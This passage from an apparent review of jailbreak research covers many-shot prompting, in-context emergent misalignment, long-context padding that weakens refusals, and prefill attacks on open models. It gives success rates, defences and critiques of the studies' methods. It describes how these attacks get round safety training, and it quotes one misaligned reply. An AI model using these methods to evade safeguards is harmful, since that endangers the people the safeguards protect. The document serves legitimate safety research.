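Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. They used one open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, and first confirmed that the likelihood of harmful answers rose with the number of examples, following a power law. They then trained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company running the model strips the special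 role tokens from user input, so an attacker can only imitate them.

The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 shots, or after 28 for the third set of requests.

| Test set | Original model | Original model, sanitized input | Trained model | Trained model, sanitized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
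| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Sanitization alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that unusual labels help the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that their small model didn't recognise that the imitation tokens marked a dialogue. A more capable model might recognise them, so the figures in the second column could be worse for larger models. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures except for insults with sanitized input, where it rated 54% of the original model's replies inappropriate instead of 73%.

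Their training also flattened the slope, which the 2024 experiments had failed to do. On three of the four test sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set it still did, but the increase was slower, and the researchers projected that the attack would start working again at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the length they could test.

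Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to the imitation role tokens in their training data. Another likely reason is that they trained on prompts of up to 49 shots for harmful requests and 65 for insults, then tested with up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long as those they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery showed that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but they did not test whether it stays flat at longer lengths.

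The training had few side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was still as good at learning a new task from examples. Its replies in ordinary long conversations became slightly worse. The Claude judge rated the original model's reply better in 53% of cases and the trained model's better in 22%.

### Defences that change the prompt

A company can also add its own text to the context. In a test with 205 shots, Anil and colleagues found that placing 20 examples of refusals before the user's prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a written warning both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. They did not measure whether the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse more harmless requests, or test attacks designed to get around the warnings.

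The position of the added text may account for much of the gap. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refusal to many-shot prompts containing 32 harmful examples and varied only its position. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave in to the attack 63.5% of the time on HarmBench when the prompt had no refusal. The rate fell to 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end, between the request and the reply.

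The results on harmless tasks suggest that the model was still responding to the request rather than to the added example. With the refusal added, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of refusing harmless questions hardly changed.

Some of the baseline figures are uncertain because Chen and colleagues report them inconsistently. They give 63.5% as Llama's rate at 32 shots in one place and as its peak, at 64 shots, in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they give 39.5% both as the rate at 32 shots and as the rate reached after a steady climb to 256 shots. These inconsistencies affect the comparison of positions less, because the differences between positions are so large.

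### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

In the experiments described above, the examples and the final question involve the same kind of misconduct. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a model that has learned one narrow bad habit starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after training models on narrow sets of bad answers. In 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context could also cause it, without any further training. They explained it as a conflict between being safe and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

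Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated what about the examples causes this. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, to exclude gibberish. In one reply to a user who asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

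The main experiment presented the same advice either as an assistant's past answers, with the next answer left open, or as documents to consult. Misaligned replies were more common when the advice appeared as past answers, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for sports advice. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples for each subject, and human raters who did not know which condition they were rating found nearly the same gap.

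A further test with one set of financial advice tried several presentations.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Example dialogue, next answer left open | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
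| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |

Neither the question-and-answer format nor the harmful text had an effect by itself. The model had to treat the text as a pattern to continue, and the pattern had to be a bad one. With the same instruction to continue, harmful advice produced misaligned replies in 54.3% of cases, while safe advice of matched length produced none. This is good evidence that content can matter apart from length. Liu and colleagues concede that part of the effect may be ordinary instruction following, since the model was told to imitate bad advice. However, the example dialogue had no such instruction and still produced misaligned replies.

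The researchers presented the advice either as the assistant's own earlier turns or as output from a software tool, then asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini went along with both about equally. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time after financial advice from the assistant's turns, but only 1.0% of the time after the same advice from a tool. A human rater who checked selected replies from these later experiments agreed with all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher than reported.

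A system message describing the material as untrusted evidence cut the rate for Gemini from 40–56% to zero in all four conditions, with 105 replies in each. Like the earlier defences, this one was tested only on fixed prompts, not against an attacker who could adapt to it.

### Whether the law still holds

Newer models resist many-shot prompting much better than Claude 2.0 did. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of harmful requests after 32 shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 became more compliant with more shots, but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. Developers may have trained against the attack, which Anil and colleagues had disclosed to many of them. The improvement doesn't extend to all uses of context. On the same benchmark, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded in 46% of cases against GPT-4o and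 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Liu and colleagues found no emergent misalignment effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, a weak one in Kimi K2.5, and a moderate one in Grok 4.1. The first three models gave no misaligned replies, but the test had only 32 replies per condition, and a model with a true rate as high as 9% would still give none about one time in 20. A set of older open models showed no consistent effect even at 128 shots, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

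In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most susceptible model, the effect eventually weakened with more examples. With 2 to 8 examples of reckless financial advice, about 40% of replies were misaligned. The share fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice is easier to recognise as a trap. But the test used a single set of examples, so the fall could also come from which examples were added, and there was no clear trend when the examples were false statements instead. The test also measured replies to unrelated questions, whereas the 2024 law describes answers of the same kind as the examples.

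These results don't show whether the law still describes compliance in newer models, because they are success rates and the law concerns probabilities. A rate of around 10% at 256 shots would fit the old curve with a much higher intercept. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$, $K=0$ and $C=50$, the typical probability is only about 4% at 256 shots but passes 50% at a little over 5,000. The same rate would also fit a model with a ceiling near 10%, where $K$ is about 2.3 and adding more examples would barely raise the rate. Only the first model would be vulnerable to anyone with a long enough context. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure the negative log-likelihood at many shot counts. Not every company lets outsiders read a model's probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of their original tests.

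## Experiments that fill the context with unrelated text

Adding hundreds of examples of bad behaviour also makes the context tens of thousands of tokens longer, and the extra length might weaken a model's refusals whatever the examples contain. Researchers test this by padding the context with unrelated text, such as chapters of a novel or random words. Padding could weaken refusals through context dilution, in which a request or a safety instruction loses influence as other text takes up more of the context.

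### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of filler at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Their main tests used six open models released in 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, the filler and one of 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

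One experiment used three sets of harmful questions and answers to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of context length. Each set filled about 128,000 tokens, but one had 128 long examples, one had 512 of medium length and one had 2,048 short ones. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models.

| Examples | Llama 3.1 70B, 128 examples | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128 examples | Qwen 2.5 7B, full context |
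|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 88% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Medium | 4% | 85% | 4% | 87% |
| Short | 68% | 80% | 2% | 64% |

With 128 examples, the success rate depended heavily on their length. With a full context, all three sets usually succeeded, so total length predicted success better than the number of examples did. Only these two models showed the jump. In the other four, a full context of harmful examples succeeded at most 14% of the time, and never in Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.2 3B.

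The success rate didn't rise steadily with length either. For Llama 3.1 70B and the medium examples, it went from 3% with no examples to 49% with two, stayed at or below 4% with 8 to 256, and then jumped to 85% with 512. That last jump came at the limit of the context these models support, where they may have been failing in other ways too.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, a single pair repeated over and over, essays by the investor Paul Graham, and mock-Latin placeholder text (lorem ipsum).

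| Filler (about 128,000 tokens) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 87% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful pair, repeated | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless pair, repeated | 85% | 8% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |
| Dummy text | 95% | 18% |

In Llama 3.1 70B, dummy text had a higher success rate than harmful examples, and a repeated harmless pair did as well as the harmful examples. The researchers conclude that context length is the main factor and that the content of the filler matters little. The claim about length is too strong for these figures. At the same length, the success rate ranged from 15% to 95% in one model and from 4% to 87% in the other, so the content mattered a great deal. The results do show that harmless filler can have a large effect and that the most effective filler differs between models.

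Harmless text also had large effects at much shorter lengths. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 3% of requests at about 500 tokens, 91% at about 8,000 and 15% at 128,000. Compliance rose and then fell, which a simple effect of length would not produce.

### Why the results differ from the many-shot experiments

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that the content of the examples mattered, and that harmful answers became steadily more likely as the number of harmful examples grew. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement.

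The most important caveat is that Kim and colleagues' comparisons of filler started the prompt with a role instruction telling the model its restrictions no longer applied. They tested a neutral instruction only with harmful examples. In that test, Llama 3.1 70B still reached 78% success with a full context and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 92%, but the early peaks disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed at or near zero throughout. The tests show that harmless padding can make an existing jailbreak more effective, but not that it can cause one by itself. Because the role instruction came before the filler, long filler may also have weakened its effect, which would fit the fall in success at middle lengths.

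The researchers kept only requests that the models had refused when given the neutral instruction and no filler. The success rate under that instruction therefore started near zero, and any change in the models' behaviour could only raise it.

The two studies also used different measures. Anil and colleagues relied largely on the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B this value fell steadily with more harmful examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero. Both findings can be correct, because a harmful answer can become more likely without changing any reply.

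Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write them. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful examples may work better when a model has not seen similar ones before. This could also explain why mixing topics strengthened the attack in 2024 but gave no consistent advantage in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Safety training is probably another part of the explanation. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Before its training as an assistant, the 8B model was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the 2024 results would predict. After that training, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones worked better. This comparison covers one small model, but it suggests that training made the model more resistant to a particular kind of context, not more robust in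 general.

Content also mattered for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model that Kim and colleagues tested with its filters off. The model complied with 31% of requests after 512 different harmful examples, 3% after a harmless pair repeated 512 times, and 1% after a repeated harmful pair.

The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. The GPT-4o judge's instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. The judge was right on 96% of a set of 500 answers, but a model that rambles after 128,000 tokens of dummy text may produce replies unlike those in that set. The judge could count some of these as acceptance even if they contain nothing harmful.

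### When the model loses its abilities too

A model that can no longer follow its context may stop refusing, but it may also become unable to do what the request asks. This is easiest to see in agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search or email. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. They used the easiest version, which tells the agent which tool to call first and spells out the steps, so that failures would more likely come from the padding.

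The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. It came before or after the real task. The researchers recorded the refusal rate and a harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed.

With random tokens after the task, the four models reacted differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it.
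- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but its results section describes it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%. The direction of the change is clear, but its size is not.
- GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most padding it could handle.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens, then more as it approached its maximum context length.

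Performance on harmless tasks fell as well. GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero, even though Grok's advertised limit is two million tokens. This makes the harm scores hard to interpret. If $r$ is the share of harmful tasks that an agent refuses and $a$ is the average share of a task it completes when it tries, the harm score is roughly

$$H=(1-r)\,a$$

A lower score could mean more refusals or less ability. For GPT-4.1-nano, the harmless tasks give a rough estimate of $a$. The formula gives $0.95\times0.80=0.76$ without padding and $0.60\times0.40=0.24$ with 200,000 tokens of padding. This threefold fall matches the one Hadeliya and colleagues observed. In this estimate, the loss of ability halves the score, while the extra refusals reduce it by a little over a third.

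The refusal rate is also an unreliable measure. An agent that has lost track of its task might reply that it can't help, which a judge could count as a refusal. It might also write something irrelevant, which would lower the refusal rate without making the agent more willing to do harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals were unrelated to safety training. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, even though its performance was still getting worse.

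Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, while its performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000. The early fall is therefore better evidence of weaker safety than the refusal rate at 200,000 tokens, where the agent could do almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 percentage points on harmless tasks, and its refusals changed little until it neared its limit. GPT-5's refusals can't be compared with its performance on harmless tasks at long lengths, because the researchers stopped its harmless tests at 10,000 tokens to save money.

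Most refusals came as soon as the agent had read the task, but in longer contexts a larger share came only after it had used a tool, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that stops halfway may already have gathered information or sent a message. Late refusals also show that agents don't always decide to refuse in their first few tokens.

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated safety from ability differently, by measuring refusals and harmful answers independently. They tested four chat models on 80 requests from HarmBench, the public benchmark also used in the many-shot tests. They put each request first and added harmless text on a related subject after it. A reply counted as a non-refusal if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, and as a success only if a classifier judged that it fulfilled the request.

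| Model | Success rate without added text | Success rate with long added text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The longer context weakened refusals in the first two models but left them able to answer. The rise for Gemini amounts to only about five of the 80 requests. Mistral refused less often as the context grew, but its success rate fell slightly, which suggests that it was losing the ability to give a useful answer. Judged by refusals alone, Mistral would have seemed more dangerous with long contexts.

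### The position of the request

Padding can also move the request further from the point where the model starts its reply. Shah and colleagues kept the context at about 20,000 tokens and changed only where the request appeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate and the share of non-refusals fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning of the context to the end. A browser agent based on GPT-4o also complied more often when its harmful goal came first.

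Qwen 2.5 7B refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there. The researchers suggest that it failed to detect the request, so it neither refused nor complied. It could detect the request at the beginning or the end, and it complied more often at the beginning than at the end.

In the AgentHarm tests, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast completed less of the task when the padding came after it than when the same amount came before it. Distance from the request weakened the agents' ability to carry out the task, while in the chat models it weakened refusals. A request far from the reply may have less influence on both task completion and refusals.

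Safety instructions also seem to lose influence with distance. Earlier, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that one example of a refusal protected a model much better just before the reply than at the start of the prompt. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put book text between a safety instruction and a jailbreak prompt, mainly using Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model. The instruction worked well without the book text, but protected the model less as they added more. With enough book text, the model was easier to jailbreak with the instruction than without it.

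Dilution could explain why the protection disappeared, but not why the instruction eventually made things worse. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested small trained changes to the model that act at every token instead of relying on text in the prompt. These defences kept working at every length they tried, which supports the idea that distance had weakened the written instruction.

Shah and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the position effect. Models may give more weight to nearby tokens. Also, safety training usually shows a refusal immediately after a harmful request, so a request followed by thousands of words of other text is unfamiliar. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suggest that training rarely requires a model to connect an instruction with an action so far away from it. Neither group tested these explanations. A simpler possibility is that moving the request to the beginning leaves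 harmless text at the end of the prompt, and the model may tend to continue with similar text.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, training on long contexts should help. *LongSafety* (2024) describes a training set of long-context safety examples that improved models' safety without reducing their performance on general tasks. The improvement partly carried over to other context lengths. This is consistent with the unfamiliarity explanation, but training on such examples could also improve safety for reasons unrelated to position.

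Shah and colleagues also report early signs that an agent is more likely to carry out a harmful task when the request appears within a long history of earlier steps than when it is made directly.

### Related documents

The added text's relevance to the request also matters. Shah and colleagues found that unrelated web-page code affected Llama 3.1 8B much less than prose on a related subject did. The two texts differed in format as well as topic.

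Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison using *LongSafety*, a benchmark separate from the 2024 training set with the same short title. It contains 1,543 cases, each pairing an unsafe instruction with web documents on the same subject that average about 5,400 words. The researchers replaced the documents in 400 cases with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models tested were least safe with the related documents, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The differences were large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but fairly small for the two Llama 3.1 models.

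A related document may supply material for the answer, and it may also turn a harmful request into an ordinary-looking task, such as summarising or rewriting a text. Neither effect comes from length alone. Kim and colleagues did not test filler chosen to match the request, so their results do not contradict this result.

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models, and all were less safe with documents than without them. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Without documents, each case was judged on one answer, but with documents, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came first and when it came last. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered safely in 89.9% of cases without documents. If each of its two answers with documents had been just as likely to be safe, independently of the other, both would have been safe in 80.8% of cases. The actual figure was 77.7%, so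 the stricter rule could account for most of its drop.

It cannot explain the larger falls in the same way. The same calculation gives 54% for GPT-4o, but the measured rate was 40.4%, down from 73.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B it gives 55%, but the measured rate was 13.4%, down from 74.2%.

To study length, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with long documents, gave the models only the most relevant paragraphs, and then added less relevant ones. The Llama 3.1 models became less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. So for the GPT-4o models, the presence of related text mattered far more than its length. Length itself seems to have had some effect on the Llama models, although even the less relevant paragraphs came from documents about the same subject.

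### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, they inserted a plainly worded harmful request at a random place in unrelated book text, then asked a neutral question that pointed the model to it. They used 100 requests and contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. This is close to a direct test of padding because the request and the final question stayed the same as the context grew.

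On average, the models avoided fully harmful answers in 100% of cases without book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. Much of the drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 72% and then 55%. The other 14 models averaged 97% with 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

In other conditions, Fu and colleagues divided the same harmful objective into incomplete pieces, which the model had to combine to work out the objective. The table gives the share of cases without a fully harmful answer, averaged over three ways of dividing the objective.

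| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | In pieces, no filler | In pieces, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

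Dividing the objective had a much larger effect than adding filler. But filler made most models less safe, and more so when they had to infer the objective than when they could read it. Nearly all of the average decline had occurred by 16,000 tokens, where the figure was 43%. Qwen3-Next became safer with filler.

A model could also appear safe because it failed to find the request. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-oss-20b harmless objectives in the same format. It identified 95% of the plainly stated ones without filler but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of filler, so it may have missed some of the harmful requests too. But it gave a fully harmful answer to only one of the 100 harmful requests, so it must have refused or avoided nearly all those it found. When the harmless objectives were in pieces, it reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. Losing the ability to combine the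 pieces therefore cannot explain why its safety on the harmful versions fell, from 86% to 40% for the hardest type.

Filler had a smaller effect when the model reasoned more. With 64,000 tokens of filler and the objective split into pieces, GPT-oss-120b avoided a fully harmful answer in 12% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. Without filler, the figures were 72% and 92%. The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as unsafe only if it received the highest score on a five-point scale of harm, so partly harmful answers counted as safe.

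### How much length does by itself

Padding normally makes the context longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects in 15 safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. They placed an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to about 32,000. The share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they used copies of the unsafe passage as padding instead, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%.

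Detection therefore fell by 18 percentage points when the text grew but the harmful part kept the same share of it, compared with 51 points when that share shrank. The 18 points may be an underestimate, because each extra copy of the harmful part gave a classifier another chance to detect it. In a further test on six classifiers, keeping only the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while keeping the same amount of harmless text instead lowered it to 24%.

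These figures do not carry over directly to refusals, because a classifier judges a whole text, whereas a chat model responds to a particular request. No experiment on chat models separates length from dilution as clearly. The closest current evidence is the test that placed plainly stated requests in book text. Up to 64,000 tokens of padding reduced safety by about five percentage points on average and left several leading models unaffected. The much larger effects in other experiments came from padding combined with something else, such as a jailbreaking instruction, a related document or an objective the model had to infer. Length alone has therefore caused serious failures in a few models, but it does not reliably make current models comply with an obvious harmful request. This conclusion holds only up to 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million or more that some models now accept.

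## Experiments that fix the opening of the response

Prefilling fixes the first tokens of a model's answer, whereas the padding experiments changed what the model read before it started to answer. This makes prefilling the most direct way to test how much safe behaviour depends on the start of a response.

Let $x$ be everything before the reply, including the request, and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the reply. A model normally generates the whole reply, starting with a draw of $y_1$ from $P(y_1\mid x)$. With prefilling, the experimenter fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$, and generation starts at position $k+1$:

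$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k)$$

The model itself stays the same. Its predictions for the first $k$ positions, where a refusal would usually begin, simply have no effect. The overall chance of a harmful reply is an average over all the openings $o$ that the model might write:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$$

An aligned model can be safe because it rarely writes a bad opening, because it recovers after one, or both. Prefilling sets the probability of one opening to 1, so it measures only the recovery. Suppose a model starts to comply in one of every thousand replies, and 90% of those replies turn out harmful. It would give a harmful reply 0.09% of the time in ordinary use, but 90% of the time in a prefilling test.

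### Refusal openings and harmful openings

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports two such tests on older open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The tests used 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The aligned version of Llama began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned version of Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

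In one test, the researchers gave refusal openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

| Opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

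Starting the reply with a two-word refusal made the base models give far fewer harmful replies, and starting it with a longer apology brought them close to the aligned versions, which gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time without any fixed opening. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a writer who starts by refusing seldom goes on to give instructions. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training could take a shortcut by making refusal openings more likely and leaving the rest of the reply to the base model's existing abilities. The test shows that this shortcut would work, but it doesn't show that standard training takes it.

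The other test gave the aligned models harmful openings. The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the same requests, then used the first $k$ tokens of each answer as the opening. As $k$ grew, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. A longer opening also contains more of the harmful answer, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. An opening that stops partway through a set of instructions both displaces the refusal and gives the model something to build on.

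### How deep the effect goes

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the harmful openings from tens of tokens to thousands. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and they used the beginnings of these answers as openings for other models.

On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, an opening of 25 tokens cut the refusal rate of several models from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, to less than 25% after 100 tokens and to between about 0% and 15% with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four sets.

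The researchers got these figures by letting each model write 50 more tokens and searching them for stock refusal phrases. This method has the usual weaknesses of a keyword judge, and it also misses any refusal that comes later. The curves therefore show how rarely the models broke off promptly, not how often they gave useful help with something harmful. But Zhang and colleagues include examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 continued a harmful answer for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so at least some of the missing refusals were real failures.

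### A survey of 50 open models

Prefilling is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can write the start of its reply and switch off any outside filters. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 of these models from six developers. It used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 23 types of opening with five variants of each. Two automated judges scored the replies without seeing the openings. An attempt counted as a success only if one judge rated the reply as strong, practical help and the other labelled it harmful, which is a stricter test than searching for refusal phrases.

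The table gives success rates for the largest recent models. "Best type" is the type of opening that worked on the most requests for that model.

| Model | 5 tries, no opening | 5 tries, best type | 115 tries, no opening | 115 tries, all openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| GPT-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
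| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

The counting method raises all these figures. With the best type of opening, a request counts as a success if any of the five variants works. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 37% chance for each would give a 90% success rate. The figures in the last column are raised further, since one success in 115 attempts is enough. These rates estimate how often a persistent attacker could succeed, and they overstate the chance that any single prefilled reply is harmful.

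The columns without an opening help separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts. Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no opening, divided the replies into 23 groups of five, and reported the best group, following the same counting rule as for prefilling. Kimi's rise from 7.8% to 91.6% must therefore come from the openings. DeepSeek-R1 already gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests within five tries, so the openings could raise its rate less. For some older models, the figures for 115 tries show almost nothing about prefilling. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, reached 93.3% without openings and 98.3% with them.

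Qi and colleagues also attribute harmful replies from repeated sampling to shallow safety alignment. Random sampling occasionally misses the usual first words of a refusal, and the rest of the reply continues from that different opening. The model in the earlier example, with its 0.09% chance of harm per reply, would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 115 tries. That is close to Kimi's rate, although nobody has checked whether Kimi's failures arise this way.

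Larger models were no safer. In most families, the success rate over all openings was about the same at every size, but in one family of Qwen3 reasoning models it rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

The content of the opening made a large difference. Averaged over the six models in the table, a general expression of willingness to help succeeded with 19.6% of requests. The rate was 47.1% when the opening also named the task, and 73.7% for the most effective type. All of these openings displace the usual first words of a refusal, so the gap between the rates suggests that displacing those words is not all that matters.

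### Reasoning models

For most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. The models often wrote harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. If they had checked only the final answers, they would have counted many of these cases as refusals.

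Some reasoning models resisted these fixed openings. GPT-oss-120b usually reasoned briefly about why the request was not allowed, then refused. Openings placed in its reasoning succeeded with only 25.1% of requests, even over 115 tries. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and placed the opening in the final answer, the success rate was 100%, so the protection seems to depend on the model having a chance to reason.

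Qwen3-Next Thinking also resisted, although it was capable of giving harmful answers. A version whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests within five tries, compared with 32.4% for the original with the most effective type of opening. Both models were less resistant to openings tailored to them, which raised the success rate to 92.2% for GPT-oss-120b and 54.8% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

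When the reasoning was left empty, almost every type of opening lowered GPT-oss-120b's score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points. The model normally solves 96.2% of these problems. The harmful requests mostly called for factual knowledge, so the high success rates may not extend to requests that need careful reasoning.

### The same words in the user's message

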